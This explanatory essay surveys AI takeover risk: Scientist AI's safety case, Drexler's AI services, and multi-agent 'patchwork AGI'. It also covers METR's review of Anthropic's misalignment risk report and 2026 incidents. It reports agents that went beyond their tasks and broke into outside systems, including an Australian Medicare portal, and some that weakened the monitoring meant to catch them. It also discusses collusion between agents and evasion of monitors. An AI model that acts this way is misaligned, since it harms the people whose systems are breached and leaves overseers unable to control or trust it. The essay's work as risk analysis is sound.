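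A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of *H* too far over the whole period of use. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into groups by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. They then prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the networks are random. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share within a group. Suppose *R* is one in a billion. If *C* is a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If *C* is a billion, the bound is 1, which provides no guarantee.

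In the proof, the dangerous share of each group after training is at most *C* × *R*, so the average over all groups can't be higher. Bengio and colleagues say the theorem is simple algebra once one accepts the assumption about *C*. The safety case therefore depends on whether *C* and *R* are small, and there is no practical way to calculate either directly.

Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would take many errors that fit together. In their example, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm would require it to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

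But real errors often share a cause. A predictor that wrongly believes some kind of flattery is harmless could misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a group had that belief and it led to the harm, *R* would be at least 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues answer that a systematic misunderstanding would usually conflict with other things the predictor has learned, which would increase its loss. This is plausible for well-studied subjects but less so where data are scarce.

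They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm. Accidental correlations could still make it large, for example if the easiest networks to train also happen to be the dangerous ones. They suggest looking for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, though the claim could still be false if the search found none. The search would also be hard because random networks almost never predict well, so researchers can't get accurate ones by sampling at random.

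The case also assumes that the guardrail works over many answers when the predictor is ideal. Suppose each of 1,000 answers adds 0.01 to the log-odds of *H* and the increases accumulate. No single answer looks alarming, but together they multiply the odds by about 22,000, which turns a one-in-a-million chance into about 2 per cent. The theorem's measure of danger is also based on what the training data imply, so it excludes any hazard that the data don't reveal.

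Bengio and colleagues have a simpler result for readers who doubt the assumption about *C*. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the ideal one and would then be just as safe. More computing power therefore makes a hidden goal less likely, which is the opposite of the multiplicative rule, where risk rises with capability.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists the main exclusions from the safety case: deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, agents built on top of the predictor, attacks on the training data, and interactions between several predictors.

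### Turning a predictor into an agent

The 2025 paper describes how someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent. They would put it in the kind of loop that programmers build around chatbots, repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. A simpler version doesn't need to mention agents. At each step, the program chooses the action *a* that maximizes

*Q*(goal achieved | do *a*, events so far),

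where *Q* is the predictor's estimate. Suppose the goal is to win a contract. The predictor gives a 20 per cent chance of success for improving the product, 30 per cent for cutting the price and 60 per cent for hacking the rival bidder. The program chooses hacking. The predictor doesn't prefer that result and has answered every question honestly, but the combined system is an agent with a harmful plan.

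The user supplied the goal and the program supplied the affordances, which restored both missing pillars at once. Restricting two pillars instead of one gives little extra protection here, because a single event defeats both restrictions. Better predictions also make the combined system more effective, so the computing power that makes a hidden goal less likely could make an agent built on the predictor more dangerous.

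*Tools want to become agents*, a short online essay, argues that even asking an AI for a plan could lead to an agent. The AI is one of its controller's most useful resources, so the best plan for almost any goal may be to turn it into an agent with that goal. One commenter replies that a system told to do a finite task and stop wouldn't create an agent that carries on. Another answers that the system can stop after giving its plan even if the plan creates an agent. The risk is smaller for Scientist AI if someone also asks it whether the plan is dangerous, since an honest predictor would report the danger. But the danger would go undetected if a program queried it only for the plan that works best.

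LawZero's main defences are the guardrail and limits on access. Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask only factual questions, not questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. The contract-winning program could get around this restriction because it asks only factual questions about which actions succeed. The guardrail would have to detect that the answers were dangerous. But the guardrail is separate code, so someone who stole the predictor could run it without the guardrail. The 2025 paper says that technical measures aren't enough and also calls for laws and international treaties.

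Even well-meaning users have economic reasons to turn tools into agents, the writer Gwern Branwen argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A system that acts on its own is faster and cheaper than one that waits for a person to approve and carry out each suggestion. Branwen also argued that agents will become more intelligent than tools, because they can learn which data to collect, which experiments to run and how best to use their computing time, and that companies that refused to build them would fall behind. The spread of coding agents since 2016 supports the first argument, and the success of reinforcement learning in training models to reason supports the claim about intelligence.

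Bengio and colleagues reply that a useful system's predictor doesn't need to act, because separate code that people can inspect could search databases, run simulations and use other tools. If part of that code had to learn which tools to use, developers would reward it for making the predictions more accurate, not for changing the world. This design would provide some of the benefits that Branwen describes. But it excludes training the predictor on the results of its actions, and if such training gives a large advantage, some competitors will probably use it. Bengio and colleagues argue that their predictor could in principle predict as well as language models, but they haven't tested this.

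LawZero says its current research includes agentic extensions, and Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, presented non-agentic AI as a possible first step towards safe agents. Any goals those agents had would be in code that people can read and change, instead of hidden in a neural network. That would be an improvement, but a readable goal can still be a bad one, as the example of the program trying to win a contract shows.

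### Whether the line is too sharp

Some critics say the 2025 paper draws too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. The paper counts a chess-playing program as goal-directed, but someone could train the same network to classify moves by quality. That classifier would become a player as soon as someone started making the moves it rated highest, even though nothing inside it had changed.

A defender can reply that an agent chooses its outputs for their effects, so it changes them when people respond differently. Suppose a user does the opposite of whatever a system recommends. An agent with the goal of getting the user to sell a house would recommend keeping it. An honest predictor would still give the same estimate of the house's future price, unless the user's decision could affect the price. The example shows a real difference between the two systems, but it doesn't cover what happens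 when a user or a program acts on the predictor's answers.

How developers train a system also affects how likely it is to become an agent. A competent system rewarded for raising a company's share price over several years would almost certainly become one. Reinforcement learning on short tasks creates less pressure towards agency, and scoring answers against fixed data creates less still, though there may always be some. The safer methods might lose some of their advantage if they need much more computing power to reach the same ability.

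LawZero's later wording is more cautious. The 2025 paper called a system agentic if it could make choices in all three senses, whereas Fornasiere and colleagues call it agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three pillars. They write that removing one pillar "substantially reduces" the risks. They also point out that a system with no affordances can't affect the world, but that Scientist AI needs at least one, because a system that never answered would be useless.

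### How much risk remains

The case for Scientist AI supports a smaller takeover risk, but not zero risk. Even the risk from hidden goals in the predictor disappears only in an ideal limit. For a real predictor, the bound on that risk is very low if *C* and *R* are small, which nobody has yet shown. The safety case gives no bound for agents built on the predictor.

Suppose, for illustration, that a conventional system has a 4 per cent chance of causing a takeover through hidden goals and a 2 per cent chance of causing one through goals its users supply. If Scientist AI nearly eliminated the first risk and left the second unchanged, the total would fall from about 6 per cent to about 2 per cent. Further work on removing hidden goals would then reduce the risk very little. Using Scientist AI to check other companies' agents could reduce it further, if those companies agreed to use it and acted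 on its warnings.

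## Narrow systems that are general together: Drexler's AI services

Scientist AI would be general but have no goals. A developer could instead keep every system narrow, so that none has the range of skills a takeover would need. But people can connect narrow systems, and the combination may be able to do almost anything. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes a future in which AI becomes general this way and argues that it would be safer than building one general agent.

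### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler calls his model comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, and then stops. Some services break large jobs into pieces and find a suitable system for each piece. The collection could look like a single assistant to a user.

Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile that covers part of it. Many small tiles can cover as much as one large one. If a request falls into a gap, another service develops a new system to fill it, which takes longer and costs more the first time. Because the collection can keep extending itself this way, Drexler treats the "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) as equivalent to the "general" in AGI. His proposal places generality in the collection rather than in an individual system.

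A service with a narrow task may still know a great deal. A perfect translator would have to understand chemistry, history and human motives, because people write about all of them. Drexler sees no danger in this as long as the system uses its knowledge only to translate. But "narrow" can describe either what a system does or what it knows, and a system with a narrow task can have broad knowledge.

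The leading AI models are now generalists, although Drexler expected a single system to gain less and less from added breadth. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explains why breadth helps: a system that learns from many subjects can reason by analogy between them. Drexler's account better describes the products that companies build around those models, since these products often divide a job among several agents and tools.

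### Why a service might not seek power

Drexler expects services to be safer mainly because their tasks are bounded. Power helps with many goals, but mainly with those that extend into the future. A translation system that only has to finish one sentence gains nothing by acquiring more computers or preventing its own shutdown next week. Such efforts would waste resources, so developers who train the system to be fast and cheap to run will tend to eliminate them.

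He also lists practical advantages. Developers can test each service separately and limit the information it receives. They can get competing answers from several services and use others to check for mistakes. The systems that develop services are separate from the ones in use, so a translation service doesn't rewrite itself while it works.

This argument is mostly about agency. The collection as a whole is fully general, and it is safe only if its parts have no goals beyond their tasks and don't jointly acquire any. If either condition fails, keeping each part narrow may not help much.

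Drexler's arrangement of narrow services could fail if a customer asks for something open-ended. In his example, someone gives a system full access to the internet, including other AI services, and trains it to maximize the money flowing into certain accounts. The system might bet against a company's shares and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make the price fall. Each service it used could be doing a bounded task. Drexler accepts that there is no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

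### Scoring the parts and the whole

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of AI agents that writes a financial report none of them could produce alone. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third writes and runs code to analyse trends. A coordinator hands out the work and combines the results.

Suppose generality is the share of ten kinds of task that a system can handle. Each of the three specialists handles two kinds, and the coordinator handles one, dividing up a job. If none of these overlap, the team covers seven kinds, so its generality is 0.7. The team has the capability of its specialists and the agency of its coordinator. The other scores below are also invented, and the cutoff is 0.5 as before.

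| System | Capability | Generality | Agency | Threshold rule | Multiplicative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search agent | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Document reader | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Code runner | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Coordinator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.048 |
| All four as one unit | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.504 |

Under the threshold rule, each system counts as safe by itself because it is narrow, but the team counts as dangerous. Under the multiplicative rule, the team's score is more than three times the sum of its four members' scores, so an assessor who added those up would still underestimate the risk. A regulator that used the Future of Life Institute's tiers would have the same problem if it assessed only the individual members.

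The connections matter more than any one specialist. If the company removes the code runner, the team's generality falls to exactly the cutoff of 0.5, so the team still counts as dangerous under the threshold rule, and its product is 0.36. If the company removes the coordinator and nothing else links the specialists, three separate systems remain, each with a product of 0.036.

Drexler would probably dispute the last row of the table. He objects to treating a group of services as one agent because a client can consult one service and then its competitor, which is impossible with a single agent. He also points out that a group of rational agents need not pursue any common goal. If the coordinator only carries out one request at a time and then stops, its agency, and the team's, is 0.2. The threshold score is then 0 and the product falls to 0.126, though the team is as general as before.

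Tomašev and colleagues think that groups of AI agents can have goals of their own, as corporations do. Whether a particular group does probably depends on how it is organized. The members of a firm work towards a plan that someone has chosen, while the members of a market compete without an overall plan. The financial team is organized like a firm, so its agency depends mostly on the coordinator, and an assessor should examine the coordinator's goals most closely.

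A group can also be more capable than any of its members. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that many AGI agents could form fully automated corporations that are superintelligent even if no single agent is.

### What a narrow system can't do by itself

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues for narrowness more directly. It proposes using a safe, general, non-agentic AI to generate training data for a narrow one in a carefully chosen domain. The paper says that if the narrow AI has no expertise in areas such as persuasion and hacking, developers can have strong assurances that it "cannot by itself escape human control", even if it is superhuman in its own domain.

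The claim is plausible, but it depends on what a system knows, while Drexler's services are narrow in what they do. A protein model with no knowledge of people or computer security would qualify, but Drexler's translator might not, because it might understand persuasion very well.

The paper gives two exceptions, which apply if the narrow systems are agents that try to preserve themselves. Agents with complementary skills might collude, or a narrow agent might find a way to create more capable versions of itself. Nobody has to program the collusion, because it is rational for two agents to cooperate at humans' expense if that makes it easier for each to achieve its goals.

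Drexler replies that developers can easily prevent collusion. Collusion becomes harder as the systems grow in number and differ more in their training, knowledge and roles. It also becomes harder if they keep no memory between tasks and can't see what the others do. Someone who wants honest advice could ask several different systems for proposals and have others look for faults in them. A deception would then fail if even one critic exposed it.

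This works best if the critics differ from one another. Suppose each of ten critics has a 50 per cent chance of going along with a deception. If they choose independently, the chance that all ten go along with it is about 0.1 per cent. If they are copies that always make the same choice, it is 50 per cent. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents in a group may well be copies of one base model, which helps them coordinate. Drexler shows that collusion is avoidable, but a company trying to save money may not build the varied systems he has in mind.

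The second exception is harder for Drexler to answer, because one of the services he describes is developing new AI systems. A program that only designs and trains AI models has a narrow task, but one of those models could be a general agent with dangerous goals. He acknowledges that advanced services would make such agents easier to build, and hopes that other services would help people detect and contain them. An assessor should therefore give a system little credit for being narrow if it can build a general one.

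### General capability that nobody designed

The financial team has an owner who could ask for an assessment of the whole. Tomašev and colleagues are more worried about what they call patchwork AGI, in which general intelligence first appears in a network of agents that delegate tasks to one another and trade skills. Many companies might own the agents, and none of the companies would necessarily know what the network could do. The network might become general gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a better coordinator. The agents could also hire people for jobs they can't do themselves, such as physical work.

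They suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across enough domains to count as general. Another warning sign would be a stable cluster of agents that exchange a lot of information.

There is some evidence that groups of language models can do more than their members. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Riedl and colleagues, who found signs that such a group can provide information about a task's outcome that no member provides alone. This is far from showing that general intelligence will emerge from a network of narrow agents.

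Puelma Touzel (2026), in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, models mathematically how coordination could appear abruptly. In the model, agents do better when they take complementary roles, such as coder and reviewer. Stable roles emerge once the product of four factors exceeds one: how persistent the agents' identities are, their cognitive capacity, how clearly they can read each other's signals, and how strong their shared conventions are. The model therefore applies a threshold to the product of the factors instead of to each one.

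Suppose the product is 0.9, just too low for roles to form. If the company that runs the platform makes the signals clearer and raises that factor by 20 per cent, the product becomes 1.08 and the agents start to specialize. None of the agents has changed, so tests of individual agents would miss the transition. But the model implies that agents below a minimum cognitive capacity can't form stable roles, however well someone coordinates them. Puelma Touzel proposes this kind of transition as a mechanism for patchwork AGI. The simulated agents only play a simple game, so the model shows how roles might form but doesn't show that the resulting group would be general.

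Errors can also build up when agents work together. If a job passes through five agents and each handles its part correctly 90 per cent of the time, the whole job succeeds only 59 per cent of the time, unless someone catches the errors. In the table above, if poor communication halved the team's capability to 0.45, its threshold score would return to 0 and its product would fall to 0.252. Tomašev and colleagues say that networks will stay sparse while agents are expensive to deploy and connect. But companies are already adopting standard protocols that let agents find and use each other's skills, so these costs will probably fall, and they may delay patchwork AGI without preventing it.

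### One model or the whole deployment

Groups do have one major advantage for an inspector, because people can read the messages that agents send each other more easily than they can interpret a neural network's internals. Tomašev and colleagues argue that this could make a group easier to govern than a single AGI. They would, for example, make an agent that runs code send its requests to an agent that holds data through a monitored gateway, instead of contacting it directly. They also warn that the agents might produce far more activity than people could check, or manipulate the people checking it.

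Even simple safety checks can miss a risk if the inspector applies them to one part at a time. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) gives the example of a user who installs two add-ons for an AI agent. One can read files but can't use the network, and the other can use the network but can't read files. A safety rule forbids anything that can do both, because it could leak private data. Each add-on passes the check, but the agent with both installed fails it.

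*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents can each be safe alone but unsafe together when a dangerous ability requires two others at once and each agent has one of them. As Spera acknowledges, security researchers have known about this kind of problem for decades. The paper's more useful contribution is a way to audit a whole deployment. An inspector lists every ability and permission in it, adds whatever these make possible together, and repeats the step until nothing new appears. A computer can do this quickly, even for a large system.

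The audit is only as reliable as its list of what each combination makes possible. An inspector can write such a list for file access and network access, but nobody can yet write a complete one for several language models that plan together. Spera treats learning these combinations from records of agents' behaviour as an open problem.

Other results limit what any inspection could prove. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent that runs a harmless program, then runs a dangerous one if the first ever finishes. To predict whether the agent will do harm, an inspector must predict whether the first program will finish, and no method can do that for every program. This rules out a universal safety test for agents that can run arbitrary code, though it may still be possible to prove that a particular, simpler system is safe.

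So an inspector can't verify that generality is absent by examining one model. Tests can give good evidence that the model lacks a certain skill, which matters if it will work alone, but they can't show what larger system a customer will make it part of. The inspector has to assess the whole deployment, including the models, their tools and permissions, the links between them, and any people who do tasks for them.

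That is realistic for a closed deployment, where the owner knows every member and must request a new assessment before adding another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents as they will be used and letting them interact for many rounds in a controlled environment, because some failures take time to develop. If the agents can hire others over the open internet, the group has no fixed membership. The inspector can then report only what the group could do on the day of the test, and someone would have to keep monitoring it afterwards.

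## METR's 2026 review: low risk because capability is limited

The leading AI agents of 2026 are both general and agentic. If they can't take over, either they aren't capable enough or something else holds them back, such as their training or the safeguards around them.

Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of 15 July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that claim in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

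### What Anthropic claimed

The claim comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable internal model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release.

Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. A model might sabotage safety research or hold back effort on it, hide backdoors in code, or poison the training data of future models. It might copy itself to outside computers or keep running unnoticed inside the company. It might also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. Most of these are steps towards a takeover. Hiding a backdoor gives a model no power, for example, but a later model might use the backdoor. Honest mistakes don't count as misalignment.

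Anthropic's method is multiplicative, but it doesn't multiply capability, generality and agency. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, the company breaks down each type of misalignment as follows:

expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm expected if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents.

The formula then adds up the types. Capability affects at least two of these factors, since a more capable model could do more damage and would be harder to stop. If doubling capability doubled both factors, the expected harm would quadruple, so risk doesn't have to be proportional to capability in a multiplicative model. Anthropic rates its main claims in words such as "low" and "very unlikely" rather than in numbers, so the formula organizes the argument but can't be used to calculate the risk.

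The most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic relies on this claim when it treats the lack of observed sabotage as evidence that little sabotage is happening. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that monitoring would catch 95 per cent of such models and never raise a false alarm. If monitoring finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerously misaligned falls to about 1 per cent. If such models could hide well enough that monitoring would catch only 20 per cent of them, the chance would fall only to about 17 per cent. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

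### METR's assessment

METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes in wording, clarity and method, though Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions. Such harsh criticism would probably not have survived if Anthropic had used its veto to protect its reputation, but its power to block the review still makes the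 review weaker evidence.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a reply, but its own list of limitations overlaps with METR's concerns. Anthropic says that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognize tests more often than it thinks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

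Mowshowitz agrees with the rating of "low" but not with all the reasons for it. Anthropic thinks it would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm even from widespread misalignment it didn't know about. Mowshowitz replies that nobody would be likely to prevent harm from misalignment that had gone undetected. He also doubts that ruling out eight pathways rules out the ones nobody has thought of.

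Limited capability is reassuring even when we don't know a model's goals. Let *m* be the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned and would attempt something catastrophic, and let *s* be the chance that the attempt would succeed. The risk is *m* × *s*, so it can't be higher than *s*. If *s* is one in a thousand, the risk is at most 0.1 per cent, even if the model is certain to try. If *s* rises to one half, Anthropic has to show that *m* is at most 0.2 per cent to keep the risk within the same limit. METR's criticisms suggest that Anthropic couldn't show anything close to that.

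When the models' capability stops being limited, Anthropic would lose the main reason anyone has for believing that they are safe. They might still be safe if they turn out to be well aligned.

### How fast capability is growing

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, many of them in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

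The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year:

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

Going from 1 hour to 27 in twenty months is one doubling every 4.2 months, which is a little slower. But the tasks have changed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

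METR published its review 97 days after the date that Anthropic's claim covers. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow by about 85 per cent in that time, so METR's judgement was already becoming outdated when it appeared.

Time horizon doesn't measure takeover ability. The tasks are mostly software problems with checkable answers, and nobody tries to stop the model from solving them. A takeover would require dealing with people who resist, and a 50 per cent success rate may be far too low if one failure alerts them. A takeover would probably also take good judgement, which models are worse at. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.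 However, thousands of copies of a model could work at once, which the time horizon of a single copy doesn't reflect.

The size of a model's lead can also depend on how capability is measured. On a general index, Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead of Anthropic's other models, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. A model that is only slightly ahead on a general index could therefore be much more capable of sabotaging research.

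### How long the judgement lasts

Time horizon can still illustrate how quickly a judgement based on limited capability might become outdated. Suppose an assessor puts the risk of takeover at 0.1 per cent for a model with a time horizon of 27 hours, and expects the horizon to keep doubling every 3.6 months. The table shows three ways the risk might develop. In the first, it is proportional to the horizon. In the second, takeover is impossible until the horizon reaches 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work. The last column assumes that takeover is a single 1,000-hour project and gives the chance that a model could finish it.

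| Months later | Time horizon | Proportional risk | Threshold at 1,000 hours | Chance of finishing a 1,000-hour project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 0.1% | Impossible | Almost 0 |
| 3.6 | 54 hours | 0.2% | Impossible | 0.0003% |
| 12 | About 270 hours | 1% | Impossible | 8% |
| 18 | About 860 hours | 3% | Impossible | 45% |
| 24 | About 2,700 hours | 10% | Possible | 78% |

If risk is proportional to capability, the judgement that risk is low gradually becomes outdated. An assessor who would accept a risk of 1 per cent has a year before risk reaches that level, and one who would accept only 0.4 per cent has about seven months. The assessor can also learn from experience, because small increases in capability should bring small increases in trouble.

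Under the threshold rule, the low-risk judgement stays right for almost 19 months and then suddenly becomes wrong. A year without a disaster reveals little about how close the threshold is, because that year would look the same whether the threshold were two years away or two weeks. A large safety margin also adds surprisingly little time, since the model would reach a threshold of 10,000 hours only a year after it would reach one of 1,000.

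The last column falls between the two. It assumes that a model has the same chance of failing in each hour of work, so that the probability of finishing a task of length *L* with a time horizon of *H* is

2^(−*L*/*H*).

The chance of success goes from negligible to likely in about a year and a half, even though no single hour of the project is a threshold. A long plan fails if any essential step fails, so modest gains in reliability greatly raise the chance of success. For a 20-step plan, raising a model's success rate on each step from 80 to 95 per cent raises its chance of completing the plan from about 1 to 36 per cent. A takeover might therefore look impossible for years and then quickly become feasible, even if capability grows smoothly. Real models can sometimes notice and correct their errors, which would make the rise happen sooner.

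If an assessor believes there is a threshold but doesn't know where it is, they have to spread the probability over a range. Suppose the range runs from 27 hours to 27,000. If every hour is equally likely, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that the model crosses the threshold within a year. But if the threshold is equally likely to be between 27 and 270 hours, between 270 and 2,700, or between 2,700 and 27,000, the chance is one in three. Nothing in METR's data favours either assumption, but the second seems more natural when nobody knows even the order of magnitude.

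METR's reviews of a different risk, that AI will automate research and development, give some idea of how long these judgements last. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, because other evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key domains. METR thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, partly because that evidence relied on a small staff survey in which the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

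By November, METR was less reassuring. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. 15 July was only about five months after the February report. Growth in capability may not fully explain the change in METR's assessment, because Anthropic had reworded the threshold and METR had far more access to non-public data for the second review.

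Progress may also speed up. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably comes from AI's contribution to research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range for the speedup as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the time horizon started doubling every 1.8 months, a tenfold margin would last six months instead of a year.

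In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on risk even a few months ahead. She adds that companies' training may only have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. If she is right, a claim that risk is low should come with a date and the test results that would overturn it. METR already dates its assessments. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risk of AI agents going rogue inside four leading companies, covers just one month.

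### What the 2026 incidents show

In 2026 AI agents caused real but limited harm. OpenAI published a series of cases in which its agents misbehaved. The best documented is the breach of an Australian government website. On 19 June, someone asked an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked a public model's usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

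The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or set up lasting access. But the company didn't document the breach until a review almost eight weeks later, and then took another month to tell the responsible Australian agency. The prime minister called the breach "unacceptable". Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that three other government systems may have been compromised.

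The UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

In four other cases, Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems after their instructions wrongly said they were in a simulation without internet access. These cases are weaker evidence of misalignment, because a model that believes its targets are fictional has less reason to hold back. Anthropic found three in a search of about 141,000 test transcripts, which missed the fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later scan of about 481 million transcripts, which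 found nothing else as severe.

Three cases in 141,000 is about one in 47,000, while 9 in 43 is about one in five. The rates aren't directly comparable because the two searches counted different things, but such a large gap suggests that how often an agent causes trouble depends heavily on its task and affordances, as well as on the model.

These incidents are evidence against an all-or-nothing rule for harm, because agents with intermediate capability, generality and agency broke into systems, exposed data and left other people to repair the damage.

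Takeover could still have a threshold even if smaller incidents happen before it is reached, just as water steams before it boils. An agent that can break into a statistics portal may be nowhere near able to hold power against governments trying to remove it. But no incident so far shows that a threshold exists, or how far away it is.

It is also unclear why the harm was limited. The Australian agent failed at its first target, which suggests that limited capability protected some systems. But once it could create files in the Medicare portal, deleting some might have taken little extra skill. It probably didn't delete any because that wouldn't have helped it research medical spending. If agents' aims are what keep the damage small, making them more capable might not increase it in proportion. METR complains that nobody can yet confirm those aims, particularly for a model that is good at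 hiding them.

The damage an incident causes can also be a poor guide to its importance. OpenAI has disclosed that some of its agents weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour. An agent that does this may harm nobody at the time, but it makes any later harm less likely to be prevented.

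## A separate risk function for each route to harm

In most of the 2026 incidents, an agent did something nobody had asked it to do. But an AI system can also cause a catastrophe by doing what its user asks, in which case the user supplies the goal and the plan.

In their October 2026 model of how AI could end or permanently ruin humanity's future, Sienicki and Sienicki describe four routes to harm and give each its own function, a rule that turns a set of inputs into a risk score. Only one of the four functions has autonomy as an input.

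### Four routes with different inputs

| Route | What goes wrong | Inputs shared by every route | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous misalignment | A system acts by itself in ways its designers didn't intend | Capability, access, weakness of safeguards | Autonomy, persistence, strategic competence, degree of misalignment |
| Misuse | A person uses AI for a harmful purpose | The same three | Severity of the misuse |
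| Organizational failure | Decisions that each look reasonable combine badly | The same three | Vulnerability of the organization |
| Competitive deployment | Rivals release systems too early for fear of falling behind | The same three | Competitive pressure |

"Access" here means much the same as affordances. Persistence is how long an AI process can continue, and strategic competence is skill at dealing with people or systems that respond and resist. Generality isn't a separate input.

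Reducing capability therefore changes an input to all four functions, while reducing autonomy changes an input to one. Sienicki and Sienicki caution against relying too heavily on this difference, because the misuse function is simplified and leaving an input out of it doesn't prove that the input has no effect.

The risk from misuse depends on how much the AI adds to what the user could do alone. Suppose a skilled hacker has a 30 per cent chance of breaking into a network alone and a 33 per cent chance with the AI, while a novice goes from 1 per cent to 20 per cent. The same system adds 3 percentage points for the expert and 19 for the novice, a difference that no score for the system by itself can capture.

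*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also sorts risks by whether they come from people, AI or both. It attributes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks to people who misuse a capable model. It lists building non-agentic AI as a countermeasure for risks that come from AI, but not for risks that come from people.

### Why one product isn't enough

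If a model multiplies all the inputs together, a zero on any of them eliminates the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki want that justified for each route to harm, and they give three examples of how it could be wrong. A system that runs once and stops has no persistence, but its one action can have lasting effects. A serious failure can happen without any strategic skill. A system with no tools can still affect the world if people act on its answers.

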